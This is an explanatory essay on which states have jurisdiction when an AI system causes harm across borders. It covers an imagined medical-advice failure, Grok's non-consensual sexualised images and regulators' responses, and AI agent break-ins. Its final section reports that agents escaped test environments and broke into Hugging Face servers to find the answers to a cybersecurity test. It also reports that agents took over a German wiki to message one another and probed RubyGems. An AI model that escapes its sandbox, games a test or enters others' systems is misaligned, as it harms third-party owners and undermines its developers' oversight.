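# Who has jurisdiction when one AI system causes harm in many countries at once

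## What jurisdiction means, and why several countries can have it at once

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and events. States once exercised it mainly within their own territory and, in unusual cases, over their own citizens abroad. They now commonly claim it over foreigners and foreign events too, which the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) links to the growth of travel and of multinational companies. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives states more reason to make such claims. A company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and offer it to anyone with an internet connection, so a single fault can cause harm in dozens of countries on the same day.

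Small versions of the problem already exist. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, for defamation after the chatbot falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the dispute raised the questions of which country's courts could hear the case and which country's law they would apply. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, gives the example of cancer-detection software that was trained on data from rich countries and keeps misdiagnosing patients in poorer ones.

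An imagined case, larger than either, makes the legal positions easier to compare. A company in the United States builds an assistant that answers questions about health. Its engineers, executives, training records and most of its money are there. An Irish subsidiary runs the service from a data centre near Dublin, which also holds the logs of users' conversations. After an update, the assistant tells some people who take blood thinners to double their dose after a missed day. Users in thirty countries, including the United States, Ireland, France, Brazil and Kenya, follow the advice before the company withdraws the update. Some end up in hospital and several die. The United States is the home state, where the developer has its seat, staff and main assets. All thirty countries are affected states, because people were harmed in each.

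### Three separate powers

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers, each governed by different rules. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules that govern conduct, people or effects. France, for instance, might require companies to test health software before French patients use it, wherever the companies have their offices. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of a state's courts to decide a dispute involving a given defendant. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power of its officials to search offices, seize servers, arrest people and collect money. Kamminga (2020) explains in *Extraterritoriality* that the division matters because some uses of authority are much likelier than others to collide with another state's. For example, a statute about events abroad may annoy a foreign government, but a police raid there is a far more serious intrusion.

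Different states can hold these powers in the same case. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, gives the example of oil spills in Nigeria. In 2015 a Dutch appeal court in The Hague agreed to hear claims against Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary, and in 2021 it ruled on Shell's liability under Nigerian law. The litigation shows that a court can hear a claim without applying its own country's law, which is why it is useful to treat hearing cases as a separate category, though some British writers count it as part of enforcement.

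### The grounds for making rules

A state needs some link to the matter before it can apply its law. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, which the American Law Institute published in 1987 as a summary of the law, lists the main links as territory, effects, nationality and the protection of the state.

Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part inside its borders. The American engineers wrote and released the update in the United States, and the servers in Ireland sent out the answers, so both states have jurisdiction on this basis. Weaker territorial links are more contested. Ryngaert, for example, doubts that a dollar payment merely passing through an American bank gives the United States a real connection to the underlying deal. The same doubt could apply to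 a country where the assistant's traffic only passes through a cable.

Nationality lets a state claim jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States therefore has a claim over the company, even for decisions its staff make abroad, and Ireland has a claim over the subsidiary.

The effects doctrine lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. It comes from American competition law. In a 1945 case against the Aluminum Company of America, a US federal appeals court treated it as settled that a state may impose liability on foreigners for conduct abroad with harmful consequences at home. Germany, France and the European Union (EU) have since relied on the same idea, and Kamminga counts EU competition cases involving Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google among its uses. States still disagree about the doctrine's exact content.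 The word "substantial" is vague. A state where hundreds of patients were poisoned clearly meets the test, but a state where one patient briefly felt dizzy may not.

The protective principle lets a state claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that threatens its essential interests. The usual examples are coups, terrorism, counterfeiting currency and forging passports. The principle's limits are poorly defined. It might cover an AI system that forged passports, but it would not normally cover one that gave bad medical advice.

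Kamminga adds two further grounds, both mostly for criminal law. One is the nationality of the victim, which lawyers long disputed but treaties on torture and terrorist bombing now include. Kenya might cite it if a Kenyan tourist had taken the overdose in Spain. The other is universality, which lets any state try certain grave crimes such as genocide. It does not apply to a careless software update. Kamminga argues that fitting one of the grounds does not automatically make a claim lawful, because some are much stronger than others and states tend to pick whichever suits their policy. The newer edition of the Restatement, from 2018, accordingly sets a more basic requirement for all of them, a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate.

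### The Lotus case

Discussion of these limits still begins with a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus and the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt collided on the high seas. The Boz-Kourt sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and the Turkish captain, Hassan Bey. A criminal court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds, and gave Hassan Bey slightly more. France protested, and the two governments agreed to put the question of jurisdiction to the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

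France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

Under the judgment, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. The Court said this applied even at sea, where a warship would break international law by sending an officer aboard a foreign vessel to take evidence about a collision. Within its own territory, however, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws to events abroad and let its courts hear cases about them, and it needs no specific permission to do so.

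The Court then had to decide where the offence happened. It treated a ship on the high seas like the territory of the state whose flag it flies. The carelessness began on the Lotus and the deaths happened on the Boz-Kourt, so in legal terms the offence touched both French and Turkish territory. The judges noted that courts in many countries already treated an offence as committed at home if its effects occurred there, and they found no rule against this. In their view, the carelessness and the deaths were inseparable parts of one offence, so each state could try the whole incident. That reasoning applies quite directly to the health assistant, with the American engineers in the place of Demons and a hospital ward in Nairobi in the place of the Boz-Kourt.

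The permissive half of the Lotus judgment has always had critics. Judge Loder objected in dissent that on the majority's view "every door is open unless it is closed" by treaty or custom. Kamminga points to the odd facts, the tied vote and the age of the decision, and finds that in practice states expect a sufficient connection and do not act as though anything not forbidden were allowed. Max Huber, the president whose vote settled the case, wrote a year later, as arbitrator in a dispute over the island of Palmas, that a state's exclusive competence over its own territory was the starting point for most questions between states. The ban on acting in another state's territory remains uncontroversial, and Kamminga concludes that such action is "absolutely unlawful" without the host state's consent.

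The argument over the permissive reading changes little for the thirty states in the example, because people were injured in each of them, and that is a connection under any theory of jurisdiction. It would matter if a thirty-first state, where nobody used the assistant, wanted to punish the company.

Turkey could imprison Demons because his ship, the Lotus, carried him to Constantinople. If the ship had turned back to Marseille, Turkey would have had the same right to make the law and hear the case, but it would not have had him in custody.

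### No ranking among valid claims

The Court called the Lotus a case of concurrent jurisdiction, meaning that France and Turkey both had jurisdiction. It did not say which country should go first, and general international law still has no rule for deciding that. No ground for jurisdiction formally outranks another, so an American claim based on territory does not defeat a Brazilian claim based on effects.

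American courts came closest to building such a rule. In competition cases from the 1970s on, some of them weighed the interests of the United States against those of the other countries involved and declined jurisdiction where the foreign interest was stronger. The 1987 Restatement presented this test of reasonableness as part of international law. The 2018 edition dropped that position because "state practice does not support a requirement of case-by-case balancing". Ryngaert would have welcomed such a requirement but found only two decisions supporting it, one German and one American. But in 1988 the EU's Court of Justice refused to let such considerations limit EU competition law, and in 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to British reinsurers that the United Kingdom already regulated.

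Ryngaert still thinks that judges should weigh foreign interests, and derives this duty from broader principles such as non-intervention, proportionality and the prohibition on abusing a right. These principles are a good reason for restraint, but they do not determine which of thirty governments' investigations of the health assistant comes first. Two careful judges in different countries could weigh the same interests and each conclude that their own state should proceed.

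States can agree by treaty on whose jurisdiction takes priority, and they have done so for particular subjects. Article 97 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea reversed the Lotus result by allowing only the ship's flag state or the accused officer's own state to prosecute after a collision on the high seas. Agreements about troops abroad often give the soldiers' home state exclusive jurisdiction over their crimes. A general code seems a long way off. The International Law Commission, the body of jurists that drafts rules of international law for the United Nations, put extraterritorial jurisdiction on its long-term programme in 2006, but by 2020 it had produced only a note by its secretariat, according to Kamminga.

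Where no treaty applies, countries settle many competing claims to jurisdiction through power and diplomacy. Belgium and Spain narrowed their laws on universal jurisdiction after protests over cases against senior American and Israeli officials. The United Kingdom in 1980 and the EU in 1996 responded to American legislation with "blocking statutes", laws against complying with certain foreign measures. One government can then order a company to do what another forbids. Governments sometimes cooperate instead, as when American and EU officials consult each other on mergers that both must approve.

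### Which state has which power over the assistant

The three powers spread very unevenly across the thirty states.

| State | Make rules | Hear cases | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes: the engineers worked there, the company is American and users came to harm there | Yes: the company is at home there | Yes, over staff, training records, the model and most of the money |
| Ireland | Yes: the servers and subsidiary are there, and users came to harm there | Yes over the subsidiary; over the American parent, it depends on the rules for Irish courts | Yes, over the data centre, the logs and the subsidiary's assets |
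| France, Brazil, Kenya and 25 others | Yes: users came to harm there | Depends on each country's rules for its own courts | Only over people and property inside the country |

All thirty countries can make rules, and those rules may differ. Oweke describes how much national approaches already vary: Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector rules, India on non-binding guidelines, and Brazil has a draft law that sorts AI uses by risk. The same update could therefore be a crime in one country, a regulatory breach in another and lawful in a third.

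A court's power to hear a case depends mostly on domestic law. In Europe, the general rule is that claimants can sue a defendant in the state where it is domiciled. The US Supreme Court requires a defendant to be "essentially at home" in the place of the suit if the claim is unconnected with that place. Whether international law sets any outer limit is disputed. The 2018 Restatement recognises no limit in civil cases apart from the immunity of foreign states and similar protections. Ryngaert and several other scholars argue that some connection must be necessary, because a court that summons a foreigner also projects its state's authority abroad. Separate rules govern the victims' choice among these courts, which the case of Volkswagen's emissions software tested.

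The power to enforce is far more limited. Brazilian police cannot search the company's offices in the United States, and French investigators cannot enter the data centre near Dublin, unless the host state agrees, either case by case or in advance by treaty. Within Brazil, the authorities can freeze a local bank account, order network operators to block the service, or arrest an executive who lands in São Paulo, much as Turkey arrested Demons. If the company has no assets or staff in Brazil, a Brazilian fine may go unpaid, as regulators found with the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI.

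Internet companies have faced this problem before, and courts have sometimes found a solution. CADE's *Jurisdiction*, a guide to internet law, describes a French case against Yahoo!, whose American auction site offered Nazi objects that were legal to sell in the United States but not in France. The court ordered Yahoo! to identify visitors from France and block those pages for them, so each country's law applied within its own territory. A similar order would protect French users of the health assistant but leave the dangerous update running everywhere else.

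Courts have given mixed answers on broader orders. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's "right to be forgotten" does not require search engines to remove results outside the EU. That same year it held, in an Austrian politician's case against Facebook Ireland, that a national court may order the removal of defamatory posts worldwide, within the framework of international law. Ryngaert notes that the judges did not say which international law they meant. A French court that wanted the update withdrawn in all thirty countries could cite the Facebook ruling, but to enforce its order it would still need the company to have assets or business in France, or help from Ireland or the United States.

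Tran imagines a harder case, in which a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model that an American company lets anyone download. If the chatbot gives false health information, the Southeast Asian firm's liability is relatively clear because it operates locally. The American company's responsibility is unsettled, and the company may have no presence in the country where patients fell ill.

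### The home state's duty to prevent harm abroad

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to act, and it is distinct from state responsibility, which concerns what a state owes to other states. A developer's home state may have full jurisdiction over the developer and break an obligation to its neighbours by not using any of it.

The classic case concerned a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, whose fumes damaged land in the state of Washington. The United States complained to Canada, and under a 1935 convention Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932. Both governments sent the remaining questions to three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian. Their final award, reported in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another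 state, when the harm is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Although a private company ran the smelter, the arbitrators held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct. They also imposed permanent controls on its operation.

Lawyers often cite the Trail Smelter award, though it had a limited legal basis. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so they borrowed from US Supreme Court cases between American states. Canada had also accepted responsibility for the damage in the convention that set up the tribunal, so it did not have to be brought there against its will.

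Sixty years later the International Law Commission turned the idea into nineteen draft articles. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) require the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. This is a standard of due diligence, so a state must make a proper effort but does not guarantee the result. A government that licensed and inspected a plant sensibly would not break the duty merely because the plant exploded. The state of origin must also require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, assess the risk, and send its assessment to the states that the activity may affect. In an emergency it must notify them "without delay and by the most expeditious means" and pass on the relevant information it has.

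This gives affected states a voice but little more. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), they cannot veto the activity. When several states claim authority over an activity, the commentary gives priority to territory, but only to decide which of them owes the duty of prevention. The Commission says it does not aim to settle conflicts of jurisdiction in general. Even that limited rule fits the health assistant badly. A state of origin is one where people plan or carry out the activity, and here the planning happened in the United States and the service ran from Ireland, so both could qualify.

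The scope of the articles is a more serious obstacle. They cover only activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". An overdose is physical, and harm to persons counts. But only text crossed the border, and each patient then chose to act on it. A government that wanted to avoid the duty would have a respectable argument that this phrase excludes such cases.

The articles are also not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The underlying duty has a firmer basis, because the International Court of Justice has confirmed it as part of international environmental law. Extending it to software is a further step. *Confronting Catastrophic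 Risk* (2025) proposes one way to do this, through the precautionary principle, under which states must act against severe risks to human health before the evidence is conclusive. It also suggests that human rights tribunals could hear such cases, since they already have the power to take complaints. It is uncertain how many judges would accept the principle as binding law for AI.

But if the United States accepted that the articles covered the assistant, it would have to warn the other affected states as soon as it learned of the emergency. It could still withhold industrial secrets under Article 14, provided that it cooperated in good faith and shared as much information as it could. The company might well claim that the details of the update were industrial secrets.

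## Grok's sexualised images: regulators in many countries act on one system

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs without their consent. A user could reply to someone's picture with a short instruction, and Grok's account would publicly post an altered version. Some of the people were children, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes images that put them in sexualised positions or showed physical harm to them.

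The corporate structure resembles that of the imagined health assistant. The American company xAI developed Grok and owns the social network X. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI. In Europe, an Irish subsidiary, X Internet Unlimited Company, provides X. The United States is therefore the home state, Ireland has a claim over the subsidiary, and every country where people appeared in the images is an affected state.

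### How many images there were

Most accounts repeat figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had already been in litigation with X. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's account produced over eleven days from 29 December, sorted them with the help of software, and scaled up the results. They estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images, or some 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

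The second number rests on only about a hundred images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The group's definition of "sexualised" also includes images of people in swimwear, which are legal in many countries. Neither figure is a count of crimes, and Vergnolle's claim of "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images is stronger than the estimate supports.

The New York Times made its own count in January, finding 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The two estimates cover slightly different periods and categories, but both are in the millions.

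### What X changed

On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's public account. Critics objected that this turned the abuse into a paid feature. By 15 January X had also stopped the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to Politis' *'X' Rated*, this applied to all users, including subscribers, and X also said it had removed sexualised images of children and banned the users who made them.

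In the same announcement, X said it would also use location blocking to stop people generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where that was illegal. This measure was narrower than the ban on editing photographs through the public account, which applied worldwide.

Location blocking estimates where a user is, usually from their internet address, and withholds a feature or page there. The French court imposed the same remedy on Yahoo!, and it makes sense when the harm comes from seeing something, such as a page of Nazi objects. But the main harm of a photograph altered to undress someone falls on the person in it, who may live in another country. If a user in a country with no relevant law makes a sexual image of a woman in Manchester, blocking British users does not help her much. Her colleagues may not see the image on X, but it still exists and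 anyone can copy it. Users can also hide their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country.

The laws on these images were also changing. In the United Kingdom, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already an offence in January, but creating or requesting one became unlawful only on 6 February. A company that blocks only what each country forbids has to follow dozens of such changes and make the first judgement about what each law means.

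### Governments outside Europe

By 26 January, authorities in at least eight countries had confirmed some action, according to *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026). They used the laws they already had. The table shows the position of the authorities outside Europe in January and early February 2026.

| Authority | Legal basis | What it wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's electronics and IT ministry | IT law, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts only if they meet certain duties | An account of the failures and a remedy | X blocked more than 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts; officials found this insufficient |
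| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications law | Safeguards against sexualised images | Blocked Grok in early January; restored access later that month after X added safeguards |
| Indonesia's communication and digital ministry | Registration and content rules for online services | Formal registration and changes to moderation | Restricted access; X promised improvements; access returned conditionally at the start of February |
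| Brazil's consumer agency, data protection authority and federal prosecutors | Consumer and data protection law | An end to the images within 30 days, with systems to find and remove them | Threatened administrative and legal action |
| Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Online safety law | Details of X's safeguards | Request for information; no formal proceedings |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Federal private-sector privacy law | Proof of valid consent to use people's data | Widened an existing investigation of X to include xAI |
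| California's attorney general | State law on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | An immediate stop, in a cease-and-desist letter | Opened an investigation of xAI |

Malaysia and Indonesia got the quickest results. Each could order network operators on its own territory to cut off the service, so neither needed to seize servers or question engineers. India made a less direct threat, that X could lose its legal shield, which would let Indian courts treat it as responsible for what its users posted. This mostly produced a list of deleted posts and accounts, and Indian officials complained that X had not dealt with the underlying policy failures.

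California, unlike the other jurisdictions, is in the company's home country, so it had no trouble asserting jurisdiction. Its intervention also makes it harder to present the whole regulatory response as foreign interference in American speech.

### Two leads inside the European Union

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission itself supervises the most demanding duties of platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the 27 member states did not have to decide which of them would act first. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) gives Articles 34 and 35 as the legal basis. These articles require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services.

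A platform must also send the European Commission a special risk assessment before launching functions with a critical impact on its risk profile, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation covers whether X did so for Grok. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X could not excuse this by calling Grok a separate product from a separate company, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and a platform should not be free to choose which parts of itself to assess.

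The Commission can impose large fines and temporarily suspend the service across the EU. On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened the case, Vergnolle was still urging it to reach a meaningful result. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new prohibition or needed to enforce its existing law more vigorously.

A different regulator leads on data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers an altered photograph of an identifiable person because the picture is personal data. Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, a company that operated across Europe could face a separate investigation in every member state. The GDPR introduced a one-stop shop: if a company has its main establishment in the EU, the regulator of that country leads on cross-border cases. The lead regulator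 investigates, then sends a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it does not accept a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, issues a binding decision on the dispute. In urgent cases, another regulator may impose measures on its own territory for up to three months.

X's main EU establishment is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the EU's data protection oversight of the company. The commission opened an inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and another on 17 February 2026 into the sexualised images. In the second, it is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data this way, built data protection into the design, and assessed the risks beforehand. Such inquiries are slow; the commission took more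 than three years to decide a case about TikTok's transfers of data to China.

The one-stop shop gave Europe a single data protection inquiry into X, which is all it was designed to do. It did not combine all the cases about Grok into one. It settles competing claims only under the GDPR, so it does not affect the Commission's powers over platforms or a French prosecutor's powers over crimes. It covers only the EU and the three associated states that apply the GDPR, so the British regulator acts alone. It also helps only companies with an establishment in the EU. A company without one has no lead regulator, and each national authority may pursue it separately.

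One altered photograph of a French schoolgirl could therefore be evidence of poor risk management in Brussels, unlawful use of personal data in Dublin and a crime in Paris. These are different legal questions, and there is a case for letting specialists answer each one. But three sets of officials then need much the same records from the same company, and nobody is in charge of the whole inquiry.

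### The United Kingdom: one regulator without power over the chatbot

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was among the fastest to act. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 on 12 January. The investigation concerns the Irish company that provides X. Ofcom (2026) explained that the law requires platforms to assess the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, to prevent them from seeing the worst kinds, and to take illegal content down quickly. The following week it sent X legally binding demands for information, and a company that ignores such demands risks a fine. Ofcom also gathered evidence without relying on X's cooperation. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records an audit in February and March in which Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and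 Grok with their own accounts and devices.

Grok is available inside X and as a separate app and website provided by xAI. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by this standalone service. The Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, search services and publishers of pornography. An image that a chatbot makes in a private exchange, without searching the internet, usually falls outside the Act unless the image is pornographic, in which case the main duty is to check users' ages. The Act's illegal-content rules could therefore apply to an image that Grok posted on X but not to the same image produced on xAI's own site.

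The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, could cover part of this gap. It opened an investigation into both X and xAI on the same day, covering the development of Grok as well as its use. It is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and had proper safeguards. Since Britain alone has two regulators investigating, it is not surprising that many countries did not manage a joint case.

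Ofcom's investigation was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The update narrowed the case to illegal content, dropping the part about age checks on pornography without a finding after X fixed a fault in them. Ofcom had not yet issued the provisional notice that must come before a final decision, but it planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

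A company can stop Ofcom from using that last power by blocking British users itself. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explained that Ofcom can begin the court process only while a breach continues (Griffiths, 2026). A service that blocks British users is no longer in breach, although it could easily return. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek orders in advance. Griffiths also noted that fines are hard to recover from overseas services with no assets in Britain, and proposed letting Ofcom seek a blocking order for non-payment alone.

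### France asks the United States for help

French prosecutors were investigating X before the scandal, for another reason. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an inquiry in January 2025, after complaints that X's algorithms distorted what users saw and amounted to foreign interference. In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor, Beccuau, handed the inquiry to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces (Beccuau, 2025). The suspected offences were tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as part of an organised group.

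Paris prosecutors also asked the company for access to its recommendation engine and for data on users' posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026). Musk resisted and called the investigation politically motivated. Prosecutors widened the inquiry after Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a claim typical of Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France. After the scandal over the images, they widened it again to cover sexual deepfakes and complicity in spreading child abuse images.

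On 3 February 2026 the gendarmerie's cyber unit searched X's offices in Paris, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) also invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and summoned X's employees for the same week. X called the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theatre". It was the only step in the affair where a foreign authority could physically search for evidence, because the office was in France.

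France had to request evidence held in the United States through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. French prosecutors also sent information to American authorities. Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*, reports that in March the Paris office alerted the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to its unproven suspicion that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of Musk's companies before a stock-market listing planned for June. The French also shared parts of the file with the attorneys-general of California and New York.

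In mid-April, the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs refused several French requests in a two-page letter to the French justice ministry, which the Wall Street Journal saw. According to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026), the requests included efforts to compel interviews with Musk and X executives. An xAI official thanked the department for rejecting an attempt to make "our CEO and several employees" sit for questioning. The reports do not list everything France requested, so it is unclear whether the refusal also covered technical records, such as the recommendation code or Grok's safety settings.

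Neither Musk nor Yaccarino appeared on 20 April. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, compares this with the case of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, whom French police arrested in 2024 when he landed in Paris. Durov is a French citizen, while Musk is an American with his government's support. Uren doubts that Musk would have been arrested, but staying away removed that small risk.

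On 6 May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers in French procedure. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) named offences including complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors and unlawful collection of personal data. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which in French law makes them suspects with rights of defence. If they ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation. In August the head of the cybercrime unit, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a forthcoming book described in Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

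France can therefore pursue much of the case without Musk. An arrest warrant might also make it risky for him to visit other EU countries, which generally carry out each other's warrants. But it would not bring American records or witnesses before a French judge.

### The free-speech objection

In its letter, the Justice Department justified its refusal by arguing that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas" in a way contrary to the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech. The department also objected to being drawn into a "politically charged criminal proceeding" against an American business.

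The objection is stronger against some parts of the French inquiry than others. Whether an algorithm favours certain political views and whether a chatbot denied the Holocaust are questions about speech that American law largely protects. An American official who helped to compel evidence on those points would be helping to punish something that could not be a crime at home. Sexual images of real children are different because American courts do not treat child sexual abuse material as protected speech. By putting all of these into one file, the French prosecutors made it easier for the American government to refuse the whole request. A separate request limited to the images of children would have been harder to refuse, though a government determined to protect the company might still have done so.

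The European replies relied on territory and did not argue about American constitutional law. *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (Sultan and Hummel, 2026) reports the Paris office's response that it has no knowledge of the letter and that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence. The office had already said it aimed to make X comply with French law so far as the platform operates in France. Ofcom likewise said that it is "not a censor", that it does not order the removal of particular posts, and that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see.

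A regulator's promise to affect only its own territory is a good answer to the charge that European regulators want to set the rules for American users, but it also invites the company to fix the problem only there.

The US government has also taken the dispute to a European court. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to annul a €120 million fine that the Commission imposed in December 2025 over matters such as misleading verification marks. That case does not concern Grok's images, but it comes under the same Digital Services Act. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who called legislation to protect citizens the EU's "sovereign right". Any fine over Grok would probably meet the same opposition.

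### Did acting in parallel work?

One reading of these events is that many governments, acting separately but at the same time, forced a worldwide change faster than any treaty or international body could have. The dates fit this reading. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January, Malaysia and Indonesia restricted Grok in the days that followed, and California began its investigation on 14 January. By 15 January X had stopped Grok's public account from undressing people in images anywhere in the world.

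But no regulator had yet found X in breach of any law or fined it over Grok's images. The Commission's case and the search in Paris came after the change, so they cannot have caused it. X was also facing worldwide press coverage, and its parent was months from a planned listing. The blocks in Southeast Asia were probably the strongest pressure from any government, because the company lost users at once, though it is impossible to separate the blocks' effect from that of the other pressures.

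The other reading is that uncoordinated regulators let the company deal with each of them separately. X openly tied its location blocking to each country's law, and Malaysia and Indonesia each settled their own terms for restoring access. X has made similar local arrangements on other subjects. In May 2026 it made promises to Ofcom that applied only to the UK, including faster review of reported hate and terrorist content. Boston 25 News' *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* describes another commitment as restricting access in Britain to accounts run by banned terrorist groups.

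Regulators had a forum in the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which includes Ofcom, the Australian commissioner, Ireland's media regulator and others. Jahangir found that the network coordinates but does not enforce, and an Ofcom spokesperson acknowledged that national law limits what members can share. South Korea's content regulator has suggested that the network could one day lead joint investigations if its members had the legal authority.

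Both readings are partly right, about different parts of the service. Global pressure seems to have changed the public account, where anyone could see and count the abuse, but changes elsewhere were patchier. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people in them had not consented. In June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician on Grok's own website, along with public guides to getting round the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). A joint investigation might have spared several regulators from collecting the same evidence, but Ofcom would not have gained power over that website unless Parliament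 changed the Act.

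## AI agents that broke into other organisations: who had to be told

Grok posted its images in public, so any government could see what had happened to its citizens. Break-ins by AI agents are harder to see. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, running code and using websites and other software. In 2026, agents from two San Francisco developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, escaped from test environments and got into other people's systems. Some of the owners did not notice until the developer told them. A state cannot use its jurisdiction over an incident it has never heard of, so it matters whom a developer must tell and how fast.

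### Four episodes

The most serious break-in was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. Over several days from 10 July, OpenAI's agents broke into its servers to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of machines, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also collected credentials from machines in four regions. In an earlier notice, OpenAI (2026) listed four accounts on four other services that the agents had entered along the way, and promised to contact the owners.

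In the spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in ten years. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports about 18,000. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm.

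Independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry where programmers publish software packages, and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

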